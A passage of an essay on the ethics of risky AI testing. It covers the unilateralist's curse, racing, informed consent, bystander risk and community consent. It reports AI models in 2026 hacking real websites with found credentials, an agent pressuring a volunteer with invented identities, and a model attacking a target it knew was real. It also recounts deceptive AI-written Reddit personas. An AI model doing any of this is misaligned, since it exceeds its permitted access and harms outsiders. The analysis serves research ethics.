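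The assumption of independent errors is even weaker. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems from tests built by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had exploited a real website during Irregular's tests and used credentials they found to operate it. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* describes a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. In all three cases, the machines had internet access they were not supposed to have. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a single point of failure, which seems right. If the three companies had voted beforehand on whether the tests were safe, all three would presumably have approved them for the same wrong reason.

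Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse less severe, but they weaken the protection from majority voting much more. Suppose that all five developers make the same judgement half the time, because they rely on the same contractor, and judge independently the rest of the time. With p at 0.1, the chance that at least one of them runs a harmful test falls from 41% to 25%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.9% to 5.4%. Voting still helps, and an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that it can tolerate some correlation. But a reviewer who checks the network connection independently would help more than several who trust the same contractor.

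The model also sets the value of doing nothing at zero, which is often wrong for a safety test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests. Both steps were sensible, but a developer that skips a test may miss a danger, and if it releases the model anyway, it runs the experiment on the public instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a broader version of this argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He gives the need to build defences against other AI systems as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. The harm from inaction counts in favour of a test only if no safer test would reveal the same danger and the developer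 would not wait for one.

Some critics think that the curse has done more good than harm. Another blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that conformity slows progress and lists people who were right to defy those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. The philosophers discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall, perhaps because people used to defer to authority too much.

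The post makes an exception for fields that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, arguing that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning actors acting alone are a minor factor. The tests of 2026 are evidence against that last claim, because organisations with good intentions caused the incidents even though everybody knew that hacking was dangerous. The principle should make organisations more hesitant to run risky experiments, but Ellsberg's case suggests that it should not make employees more hesitant to warn outsiders about them.

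In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics but doubts how often it matters. He imagines a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He argues that the researcher should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. In his view, society has often built similar checks, and the curse is dangerous mainly where it has not, namely with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would combine all three, though he exempted the AI of 2016. In the incidents of 2026, the later checks were largely precautions that outsiders happened to have taken.

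### Error, conflict of interest and racing

The curse is about honest mistakes. Developers also have a financial stake in their own tests and face rivals who may overtake them. Any of these can lead to the same harmful experiment, but a remedy for one may not help with another. Better information about the risk corrects an honest mistake, but a developer with a conflict of interest may go ahead even with perfect information, because somebody else bears the harm. A developer in a race may go ahead even if it would suffer the harm itself, because it expects a rival to run the experiment anyway.

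Bostrom and colleagues treat self-interest as a separate cause of bad decisions, since an action can be good for the actor and bad for everyone else. They also regard a general bias towards optimism as unrelated to the unilateralist's curse, because it misleads even an actor who is alone. The rise in p from 0.1 to 0.3 represents such a bias, and it triples a lone developer's chance of running a harmful experiment.

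Conflicts of interest are hard to prove from outside. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a hacking test. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that building it responsibly would mean buying secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One leading AI company dismissed the concern. It may have been protecting its budget or may have sincerely disagreed, and we cannot tell which from one contractor's account. An outside decision-maker is useful partly because nobody then has to work out the developer's motives. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, objects on similar grounds to OpenAI "grading its own homework" before a release. He accepts that the model might be perfectly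 safe, but argues that no developer should make that decision.

Giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from the experiment can remove a conflict of interest, and independent review boards exist for that purpose. More information does not remove the conflict, and neither does a vote among companies that share it. Liability changes the developer's incentives by making it pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others.

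A race can push developers into experiments that they think are unwise. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice. He also believes that no lab has solved the problems of aligning and monitoring models well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, applied the same reasoning to countries in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

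Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals' behaviour matters more than people's general taste for risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people playing a two-person race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, for a higher immediate payoff but a growing chance of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when that chance could reach 90% than when it stopped at 60%, and that risk-averse players would choose the safe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only by exploring the data afterwards, and the result for falling behind was the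 weaker of the two, so both need repeating. The players also bore all the risk themselves, whereas a developer whose experiments endanger bystanders has less reason to hold back.

Fear of a less careful rival can make a race worse. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), if an actor believes it is safer than its rival, it has more reason to rush the worse it thinks a disaster would be. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the problem combines racing with error, because if both rivals believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing benefits the racer at all. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

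Openness helps against honest error but can backfire in a race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger can also increase when teams know more about one another. Developers should probably be more open about what went wrong in their tests than about how capable their models are, though a report on a hacking test often reveals both.

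A developer racing its rivals needs assurance that they will stop too. A review board inside one company cannot give that assurance, because competitors remain free to run an experiment the board refuses on good grounds. Pachocki asks for safety standards that apply to every developer, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until those exist.

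## Consent from the individuals affected

Informed consent gives each person a veto over their own participation. They agree voluntarily after hearing the purpose, risks and alternatives, and may withdraw later. In medicine, this veto usually hinders research little, because researchers can carry on with other patients when one refuses to join a trial. A veto hinders research more when one objector can stop an experiment for everybody.

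The consent rule dates from 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code, and the first requires voluntary consent. The person must be legally able to consent, be free from force, deceit and pressure, and know the experiment's nature, length, purpose, methods and foreseeable dangers. A later condition lets people leave the experiment if they feel unable to continue.

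An American national commission wrote the Belmont Report in the late 1970s, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm and weighing benefits against risks) and justice in who bears the burdens. Consent follows from respect for persons, and it requires that researchers give people the information, that people understand it, and that they choose freely.

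The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, lists what researchers must tell participants when seeking their consent (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, §46.116). Researchers must tell people that they are joining a study, what its purpose is, how long they will take part and what will happen to them. They must describe the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits, any alternative treatments and how they will keep records confidential. If the risk is more than minimal, they must say whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation. They must also give a contact, explain what may later happen to identifiable data, and say that anyone can refuse or leave without penalty. They may not ask anyone to sign away legal rights.

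### Why most AI tests escape the Common Rule

None of these duties applies to a developer's test unless the test meets several conditions, each of which excludes most AI tests.

The first is who pays for the research. According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, federal money can fund research with human subjects only if the study meets the rule. The rule generally does not apply to research that a company funds itself, although separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices.

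The test also has to count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A developer might argue that its test doesn't qualify because it only wants to know whether its own product works. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, considered this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted the argument for a tool that will only ever run on the data used to build it, but wanted a tool meant for other people to receive the same oversight as a new diagnostic test.

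The test also needs a human subject, whom the rule defines as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. This removes nearly all the tests of 2026. OpenAI was studying its models, not Hugging Face, which is in any case a company and not a living individual. The closest case is the volunteer on GitHub whom an agent under test at AISI tried to pressure with invented identities. The agent certainly interacted with that person, but AISI was studying the agent. (As a British body, AISI would not have come under the American rule anyway.)

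Even a federally funded study of people may not need their consent. Much AI research uses records collected for another purpose, and the federal rule exempts a lot of that work. SACHRP thought most of the rest would probably qualify for a waiver, because review boards would judge that the risk was minimal and that asking everyone for consent was impracticable. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rule without adequately protecting the people being studied.

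Researchers can ask for consent even when the law doesn't require it, but many don't report doing so. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found 814 papers at two large AI conferences for which researchers had collected data from people. Only 20% reported obtaining consent and 27% reported independent review. At NeurIPS, 44% of the relevant papers reported consent, compared with 3% at AAAI. Some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, so these figures measure reporting better than conduct.

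### Facebook and Reddit

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through social media. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. For two comparison groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words, a small but real effect.

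Facebook and its collaborators at Cornell University published the result in 2014. They treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent, although they had not told users about the study, its risks or any way to opt out. Cornell's review board had decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mary Gray recalls the public anger and argues that AI researchers now risk losing public trust in the same way. She contrasts the study with ASL Citizen, a project that collected about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language from signers who had consented and could withdraw their data at any time.

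The University of Zurich's experiment involved more deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, which the researchers used to measure persuasion. The researchers tailored some comments to the reader, using a second model to guess the person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. According to RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI's personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

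RNZ says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university says the committee gave only a non-binding recommendation. By the university's account, the committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have followed the last piece of advice and still run the study as designed.

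The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about it. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in New Zealand, told RNZ that no ethics committee there would accept this, and that a committee would ask how to redesign the experiment so that people could consent. He pointed to a study in which OpenAI took existing threads from the forum, had a model write replies, and asked people to score these against human replies without knowing which was which. That design hurts nobody, but the judges don't hold the opinion being challenged, so their scores can't show whether an argument would change the mind of someone who does. Volunteers could also agree in advance to debate an opponent who might be a machine, which would keep most of the realism.

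Reddit banned the university and threatened legal action. The university promised not to release the results, so the public did not even get a published finding from an experiment that had deceived users.

### The A/B illusion

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer questions whether experimenting on people without their consent is worse than imposing an untested practice on everyone. She describes an employer who suspects that workers would save more for retirement if they knew what colleagues of their age were saving. The employer could put the figures in everybody's annual letter and never learn whether they helped, or send them to a random half of the workforce and compare the two groups. Telling the workers beforehand would change their behaviour and spoil the comparison. People tend to object to the experiment but not to sending everyone the same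 untested letter, a tendency Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

Meyer applies the argument to Facebook. Earlier research had reached opposite conclusions about its news feed. Some suggested that friends' cheerful posts might depress users by comparison, and some that friends' gloomy posts might be contagious. Only Facebook could run a trial large enough to settle the question. She thinks ignoring the dispute and leaving the feed unchanged would have shown users less respect than testing it.

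Her defence covers only low-risk experiments that examine how a company's own practice affects the people already subject to it, who stand to gain from the answer. It applies only if asking for consent would spoil the result, not merely be inconvenient. She thinks that Facebook and Cornell should have sought ethical review beforehand and told users afterwards.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, objected that some companies experiment to extract more money from customers, and asked how anyone could tell these tests from acceptable ones without being notified. Meyer answered that her conditions exclude such tests, and that she had never proposed letting the researcher alone decide what counts as low risk. Gray objected that experiments look less attractive to people who have been harmed by them. Meyer agreed that the history is dark but replied that untested policies affecting a vulnerable group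 should worry us as much as tests do.

Meyer herself raises the strongest objection, which is that A and B may not be the only choices. If Facebook tuned its feed to swing an election, it should stop rather than measure how well this worked. If a new product could do serious harm, a company can test it on small groups of informed volunteers before releasing it to everyone, as drug companies do.

Her argument is useful for chatbots, within limits. A developer with conflicting evidence about whether its model's flattery harms users should find out, and it could reasonably compare the current version with a less flattering one without announcing the difference. The same argument would not justify testing a more flattering version on people who may be unwell. The Zurich study also fails her conditions, because the university had no existing practice on Reddit whose effects it needed to check.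 The argument doesn't justify experiments that affect bystanders either. Hugging Face was not using the models that attacked it, and a company attacked once in somebody else's test has no continuing relationship through which to benefit from the findings.

### Field trials under the EU AI Act

European law has required consent for some AI field trials since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The AI Act mostly does not regulate testing before a system goes on sale or into use, but it does regulate testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Lawmakers reasoned that companies should be able to test sooner, without joining a regulatory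 sandbox, if they provide guarantees such as consent, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*.

Articles 60 and 61 contain those guarantees, which apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on use. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended such trials to AI in further regulated products, such as medical devices. Member states may also allow them for products such as vehicles and machinery, which fall under a separate set of laws, once they have adopted their own framework.

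Under the amended AI Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must first write a testing plan covering the trial's aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The provider then registers the trial under an EU-wide number. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* shows that the entry also includes the provider's contact details. Trials in policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database, and those involving critical infrastructure follow a separate registration procedure. A trial may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying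 the authority and explaining why.

Before anyone takes part, the provider must explain the trial's nature, aims, conditions and length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. Each participant receives a dated copy of their consent. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, report serious incidents, and pay for damage under ordinary liability law.

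Police trials are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people concerned and that their data are deleted afterwards. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee before a test that it will have no negative effect.

The 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It left the testing rules on their original schedule, so companies can now test systems against requirements that are not yet binding. Allowing testing first seems sensible. Treating an authority's silence as approval is a weaker part of the scheme, because a trial can go ahead without anyone at an understaffed authority having read the plan.

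These articles would probably not have covered the 2026 tests even if developers had run them in Europe. A hacking evaluation is not a trial of a model for its intended purpose, and a general research assistant is not on the high-risk list. The Act also requires consent only from a "subject", meaning a person who participates in the trial. Like the Common Rule, it does not require consent from the owner of a server that the system breaks into.

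### Asking bystanders

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) examines this gap in American law. Apart from special protections in research with pregnant women, the regulations mention people outside a study only when requiring reports of unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others". Yet research can hurt outsiders. A participant in a vaccine trial may infect a partner, and visitors to a building may be exposed to recycled wastewater that only its residents agreed to test. The US government paid reparations to the infected partners and children of men in the Tuskegee syphilis study.

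SACHRP recommended that review boards look for such risks when they exceed those of everyday life, especially when the people exposed do not know about them and cannot protect themselves. It did not require their consent. A board might inform them, or decide that doing so was impracticable or would itself cause harm.

*Bystanders and ethical review of research* opposes even this. It argues that advance review exists because good science and humane treatment of subjects conflict, which has led researchers to commit serious abuses. Bystanders are not subject to that conflict, it argues, and there is no limit to the number of people whom research might eventually affect.

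The first half of this argument does not fit hacking evaluations well. AISI made its testing more realistic by allowing open internet access, which exposed outsiders to risk, much as a medical researcher gains knowledge by exposing patients to it. The worry about the number of people affected is more serious. A model on the open internet can reach anybody with a server, and none of those people can opt out while the test goes ahead for the rest. If a developer needed agreement from 1,000 organisations and each was 99% likely to give it, the chance that all of them would agree is about 0.004%. Trials that expose whole populations and research on unconscious emergency patients face a similar problem, so researchers consult the community instead.

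A developer can, however, ask the owners of the systems that it *intends* a model to use.

### Permission to break in

Security testers already work with a form of consent from organisations. A company hires them to break into its networks, which would often be a crime without permission. Before the work starts, the owner signs an authorisation that lists the systems the testers may attack (the scope). Rules of engagement set the testing hours, the forbidden techniques, how testers must handle any data they find, and whom to call if something breaks.

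Permission is valid only if the person who gives it has the authority to do so. In September 2019, police arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired them to try to get in, but county officials disputed its right to authorise a break-in at their building. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. The same problem arises constantly with computer networks, because one organisation's systems run on another's machines. Hugging Face could have authorised an attack on its own servers, but not on the application that somebody else was running at Modal.

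Computer-misuse law gives testers a strong reason to obtain consent, though it probably deters deliberate intrusions much better than accidental ones. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the intruder must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Because both laws depend on a person's state of mind, they are hard to apply when an evaluation gets out of control and a model enters someone else's system. The model is not a person, and a developer that believed its sandbox was closed did not intend the intrusion. That argument is weaker for a developer that deliberately grants internet access after earlier runs have gone wrong, but a prosecutor would still have to prove more than carelessness.

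Under the security industry's practice, a developer running a live-internet evaluation would have to list every outside system that the model may use and confirm who owns it. That check alone might have prevented the worst of Anthropic's incidents, in which an invented target had the same web address as a real company.

A developer would not need a site owner's signature to read public pages in the ordinary way, since owners publish them for people to read. It would need one to log in, submit a form, upload code or look for weaknesses. For example, a police force that publishes a form for tips about a murder has invited tips from witnesses but has not agreed to receive test data. Some companies publish standing invitations to look for flaws in their systems. A developer might use these, but it would have to check that the terms cover autonomous agents, because many were not written for them.

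A human tester who signs the rules of engagement can understand them and can be imprisoned for breaking them. A model has no such reason to comply, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The network therefore has to block every address outside the scope. Both sides also need a staffed telephone number, which would have been better than the public mailbox through which Services Australia learned of its breach.

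Requiring consent would make some tests less realistic. Owners who agree to an attack know that it is coming, and they are probably better defended than those who would refuse. Developers could reduce the problem by paying a varied group of organisations to take part and not telling them the exact date. But they could not obtain permission for an escape. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so nobody would have thought to ask it.

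### When volunteers consent and the public bears the risk

Studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology can follow every rule on informed consent even though the main risk falls on people who never consented. These studies matter because a model's score on a written biology test does not show whether a beginner could use its advice in a laboratory.

In 2024 OpenAI reported an early experiment with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, some using only the internet and others also using GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the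 internet alone or the internet and AI models for tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of the others. The AI group did better at most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, at which 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

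American rules would make it easy to overlook the risk to outsiders even in a federally funded study. SACHRP notes that a consent form must describe the benefits "to the subject or to others", but only the risks to the subject. Under the Common Rule, review boards are also not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore count a biology study's benefit in protecting the public from dangerous models, but not the risk that the study trains somebody dangerous.

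The usual consent safeguards can even increase the risk to the public in these studies. Full disclosure means telling volunteers which parts of the work would be useful to an attacker, and a volunteer who withdraws keeps the skill they learned. Screening volunteers, having them sign confidentiality agreements and replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones all protect outsiders better than a longer consent form would. If a volunteer refuses to take part because the study seems too dangerous for other people, the researchers can recruit someone else.

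## Consent from a community that shares the risk

Experimenters who cannot ask everyone exposed to a risk for consent can sometimes ask the community those people belong to. Community consent is agreement given for a group by a vote, a representative body or a consultation with power to stop the experiment. Trials of emergency medicine, modified mosquitoes and climate engineering have raised the question of who may agree on a community's behalf. In most of these trials, the people who spoke for the community had no power to stop the experiment.

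### Is it wrong to impose a risk?

The case for seeking consent can start from the premise that exposing people to a risk of harm without their consent wrongs them. An open-ended experiment, such as a hacking test on the live internet, exposes people whom the experimenter cannot list and so cannot ask. On this argument, running the experiment wrongs those people, and nobody may do it.

As it stands, the first premise would also forbid driving. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each pedestrian's chance of being killed, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone had to consent, people would end up blocking one another. One resident could veto another's car, for example, and the second could veto the first one's coal fire because the smoke is bad for people's health.

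Hansson considers several ways to repair the premise and rejects them. One is to ignore risks below some level of probability. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already objected that a theory that treats stealing a penny as a violation of someone's rights has no principled basis for such a cut-off. Another is to ask what people would agree to in a fair imaginary bargain, but people with different attitudes to risk might agree to different rules.

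Adding up the risks and benefits doesn't work either. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so by a simple sum, the managers should send the repairman in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

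His own answer starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then looks for the conditions that would override it. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. Adding reciprocity helps, as it lets each person drive because everyone else may. People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while using a product whose factory pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood.

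Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore requires that a person's exposure to risk be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this a preliminary proposal.

Hansson's rule permits driving, but it still requires experimenters to justify exposing each particular person, which takes more than showing that the total benefits exceed the total risks. Drivers can point to licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and most people exposed to traffic also use it. The hacking tests of 2026 had little of this. A few organisations ran them, and the outsiders exposed were not running similar tests in return. Website owners do benefit if the tests make models safer, and the rule allows for such indirect exchanges.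 But it is doubtful whether they get a fair share of the benefits when they have to clean up after an intrusion and the developer gains a product to sell.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. Almost any risk looks acceptable if the "system" is defined broadly enough. Hugging Face benefits from the internet and from AI research in general, but much less clearly from evaluations of hacking. Somebody also has to decide whether a system is equitable, and if the experimenter decides, the people exposed are no better protected than before. Finally, a new kind of experiment lacks the long record that lets people judge whether driving works to their advantage.

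### When nobody knows the risks

Van de Poel begins with that last difficulty. Informed consent requires the information a rational person would want, and for a new technology that information may not exist yet. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers usually know at least what kinds of harm are possible.

Van de Poel considers an earlier proposal by the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger for cases where it is hard to identify the individuals affected. Developers would publish the relevant information widely, and a group with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk would consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel notes that if the group must be unanimous, one member can still block a large benefit to society, but he doubts that a majority decision would still count as informed consent.

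His alternative splits consent into parts that different people can carry out. Developers inform the people exposed to the risk, and a democratically legitimised body approves the experiment. The people exposed can influence how it is set up, run and stopped, and they can withdraw. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority for the common good, he adds protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits.

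The right to withdraw is the hardest part to apply to shared risks. People who live beside an experimental reactor can withdraw only by moving house, and a website owner can withdraw from a live-internet test only by going offline. Van de Poel also doesn't specify which democratic body should approve an experiment, and the choice of body can determine whether it is approved. Stronger moral reasons can override any of his conditions, so a developer could claim that the need to understand dangerous models overrides some of them. He accepts that people will argue about this, offers a framework for the argument rather than a checklist, and leaves how to organise the debate for another article.

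*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to AI at work. This is an easier setting, because an employer at least knows who the employees are and can ask them or their union.

### Emergency patients

American doctors may test some emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent. A person with a severe head injury may be unconscious and need treatment before anyone can find a relative, and researchers cannot get consent in advance because they don't know who will be injured. The 1996 rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, applies only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial might benefit that patient directly. Doctors must commit to trying to reach the patient's legal representative while the treatment could still work. If they can't reach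 one, they try to find a family member, who may object.

Before the trial, researchers must also consult representatives of the community where it will take place and of the people likely to become patients. They must publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits, before the trial starts and the results after it ends. An independent committee monitors the data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says many kinds of people may speak for these communities, including clergy, activists, tribal leaders and school officials. It does not think telling elected officials about a trial is enough. For a study of traumatic injuries, researchers might need to talk to teenage boys and their parents, because young men have serious car accidents more often.

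None of these people can stop the trial. The FDA states that consultation is not community consent, and that a community cannot agree on behalf of its members. A review board decides, and it may approve a study over local objections if it records its reasons. It may also decide that the study should not take place there because of strong opposition. If the board refuses, the sponsor has to tell the FDA and any other board considering much the same study, which makes it harder for the sponsor to seek a more lenient board without disclosing the refusal.

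Public approval of emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent depends on the question asked. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the FDA by October 2017. They found data for 27 of 41 trials, covering 42,448 people. Of those asked, 86.5% would accept the trial in their community and 73% would accept being enrolled themselves, but only 58.4% approved of skipping consent in principle. The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough.

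The people surveyed also differed from the patients enrolled in such trials. Men made up about 66% of the patients but 43% of the people surveyed. African Americans made up 29% of the American patients whose race was known, but about 17% of the Americans surveyed. Approval was lower in groups with more men and more African American respondents, so the surveys probably overstated support among the people most likely to end up in a trial.

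Consultation can fail to reach the people who later become patients in a trial. In a trial that gave plasma to badly injured patients on air ambulances, anyone who wanted to opt out could request a bracelet. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey on exception from informed consent* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues interviewed 93 patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site. None recalled hearing about the trial through the consultation, and none had known about the bracelets. About 9% would have opted out. A right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know about it, although some of those interviewed may have forgotten, because the interviews took place a median of three and a half years after enrolment.

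Even so, 90% were glad that they or their relative had taken part. That figure covers only people willing to be interviewed, and only about a quarter of the surviving patients with working contact details were willing. Approval also depended partly on the result. The plasma had saved lives, and when interviewers asked people to imagine that it had not, the share who agreed with their own enrolment without consent fell from 88% to 80%.

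Recent consultations are still small. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes nine town hall meetings across five regions, attended by 156 people in total. Attendees broadly supported the trial and wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they had been enrolled.

The emergency research exception to consent covers patients who are already in danger and may benefit from the treatment. A developer might cite it as a precedent because it cannot know in advance whose systems an escaped model will reach, but Hugging Face was in no danger until OpenAI's test began.

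### Two votes in the Florida Keys

Oxitec, a British company, modifies *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and Zika, so that their offspring die before they can breed. It had been proposing a release in the Florida Keys since 2011, and by 2016 it planned to release three million males at Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West.

In November 2016, Key Haven and the surrounding Monroe County voted on the trial in separate ballot questions. Key Haven rejected it by 419 votes to 224, while the county approved it by 23,218 to 16,912 (Roen, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*).

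Neither vote was binding, and the decision belonged to the five elected members of the local mosquito control board. Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial* reports that most of them had said they would follow the public vote, but the two votes produced conflicting results. The board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. *Paradise altered* (White, 2021) recounts that officials approved the trial for elsewhere in the Keys. Key Haven's vote got the trial moved, though the community had no power to stop it.

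That trial never took place. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over responsibility for approval from the FDA, and Oxitec applied again with a new version of the mosquito. The EPA invited public comments for 30 days in 2019 and received 31,174 against the release and 56 in favour. It approved the release in May 2020. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial* lists a public workshop in June, a webinar in July and a board vote of four to one in favour on 18 August. The board also rejected a proposal for another referendum, according to *GMO mosquitoes approved for release in Florida Keys* by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. The release phase ended in summer 2024.

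Residents of the Keys never voted on the mosquito that Oxitec released; the one voters approved in 2016 was different. Comments to the EPA were a poor substitute for a vote because anyone could send one, not just residents. An earlier petition against the trial had gathered more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys.

Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, argue that living near a release does not make someone a research subject, because the researchers are studying insects and the released mosquitoes are mostly males, which don't bite. On this view, researchers need a resident's consent if they take blood, ask survey questions or record data about the household, but requiring consent from everyone nearby would block important science without a clear ethical reason.

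Kolopack and her colleagues are probably right about the legal category, and bystanders to AI tests fall outside it for a similar reason. But the legal category doesn't settle what the residents were owed. Before the vote, residents put up "No Consent" signs around Key Haven to object to a decision about where they live. Kolopack and her colleagues also call fair and legitimate authorisation for such trials a critically important question.

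### A balloon and a salt sprayer

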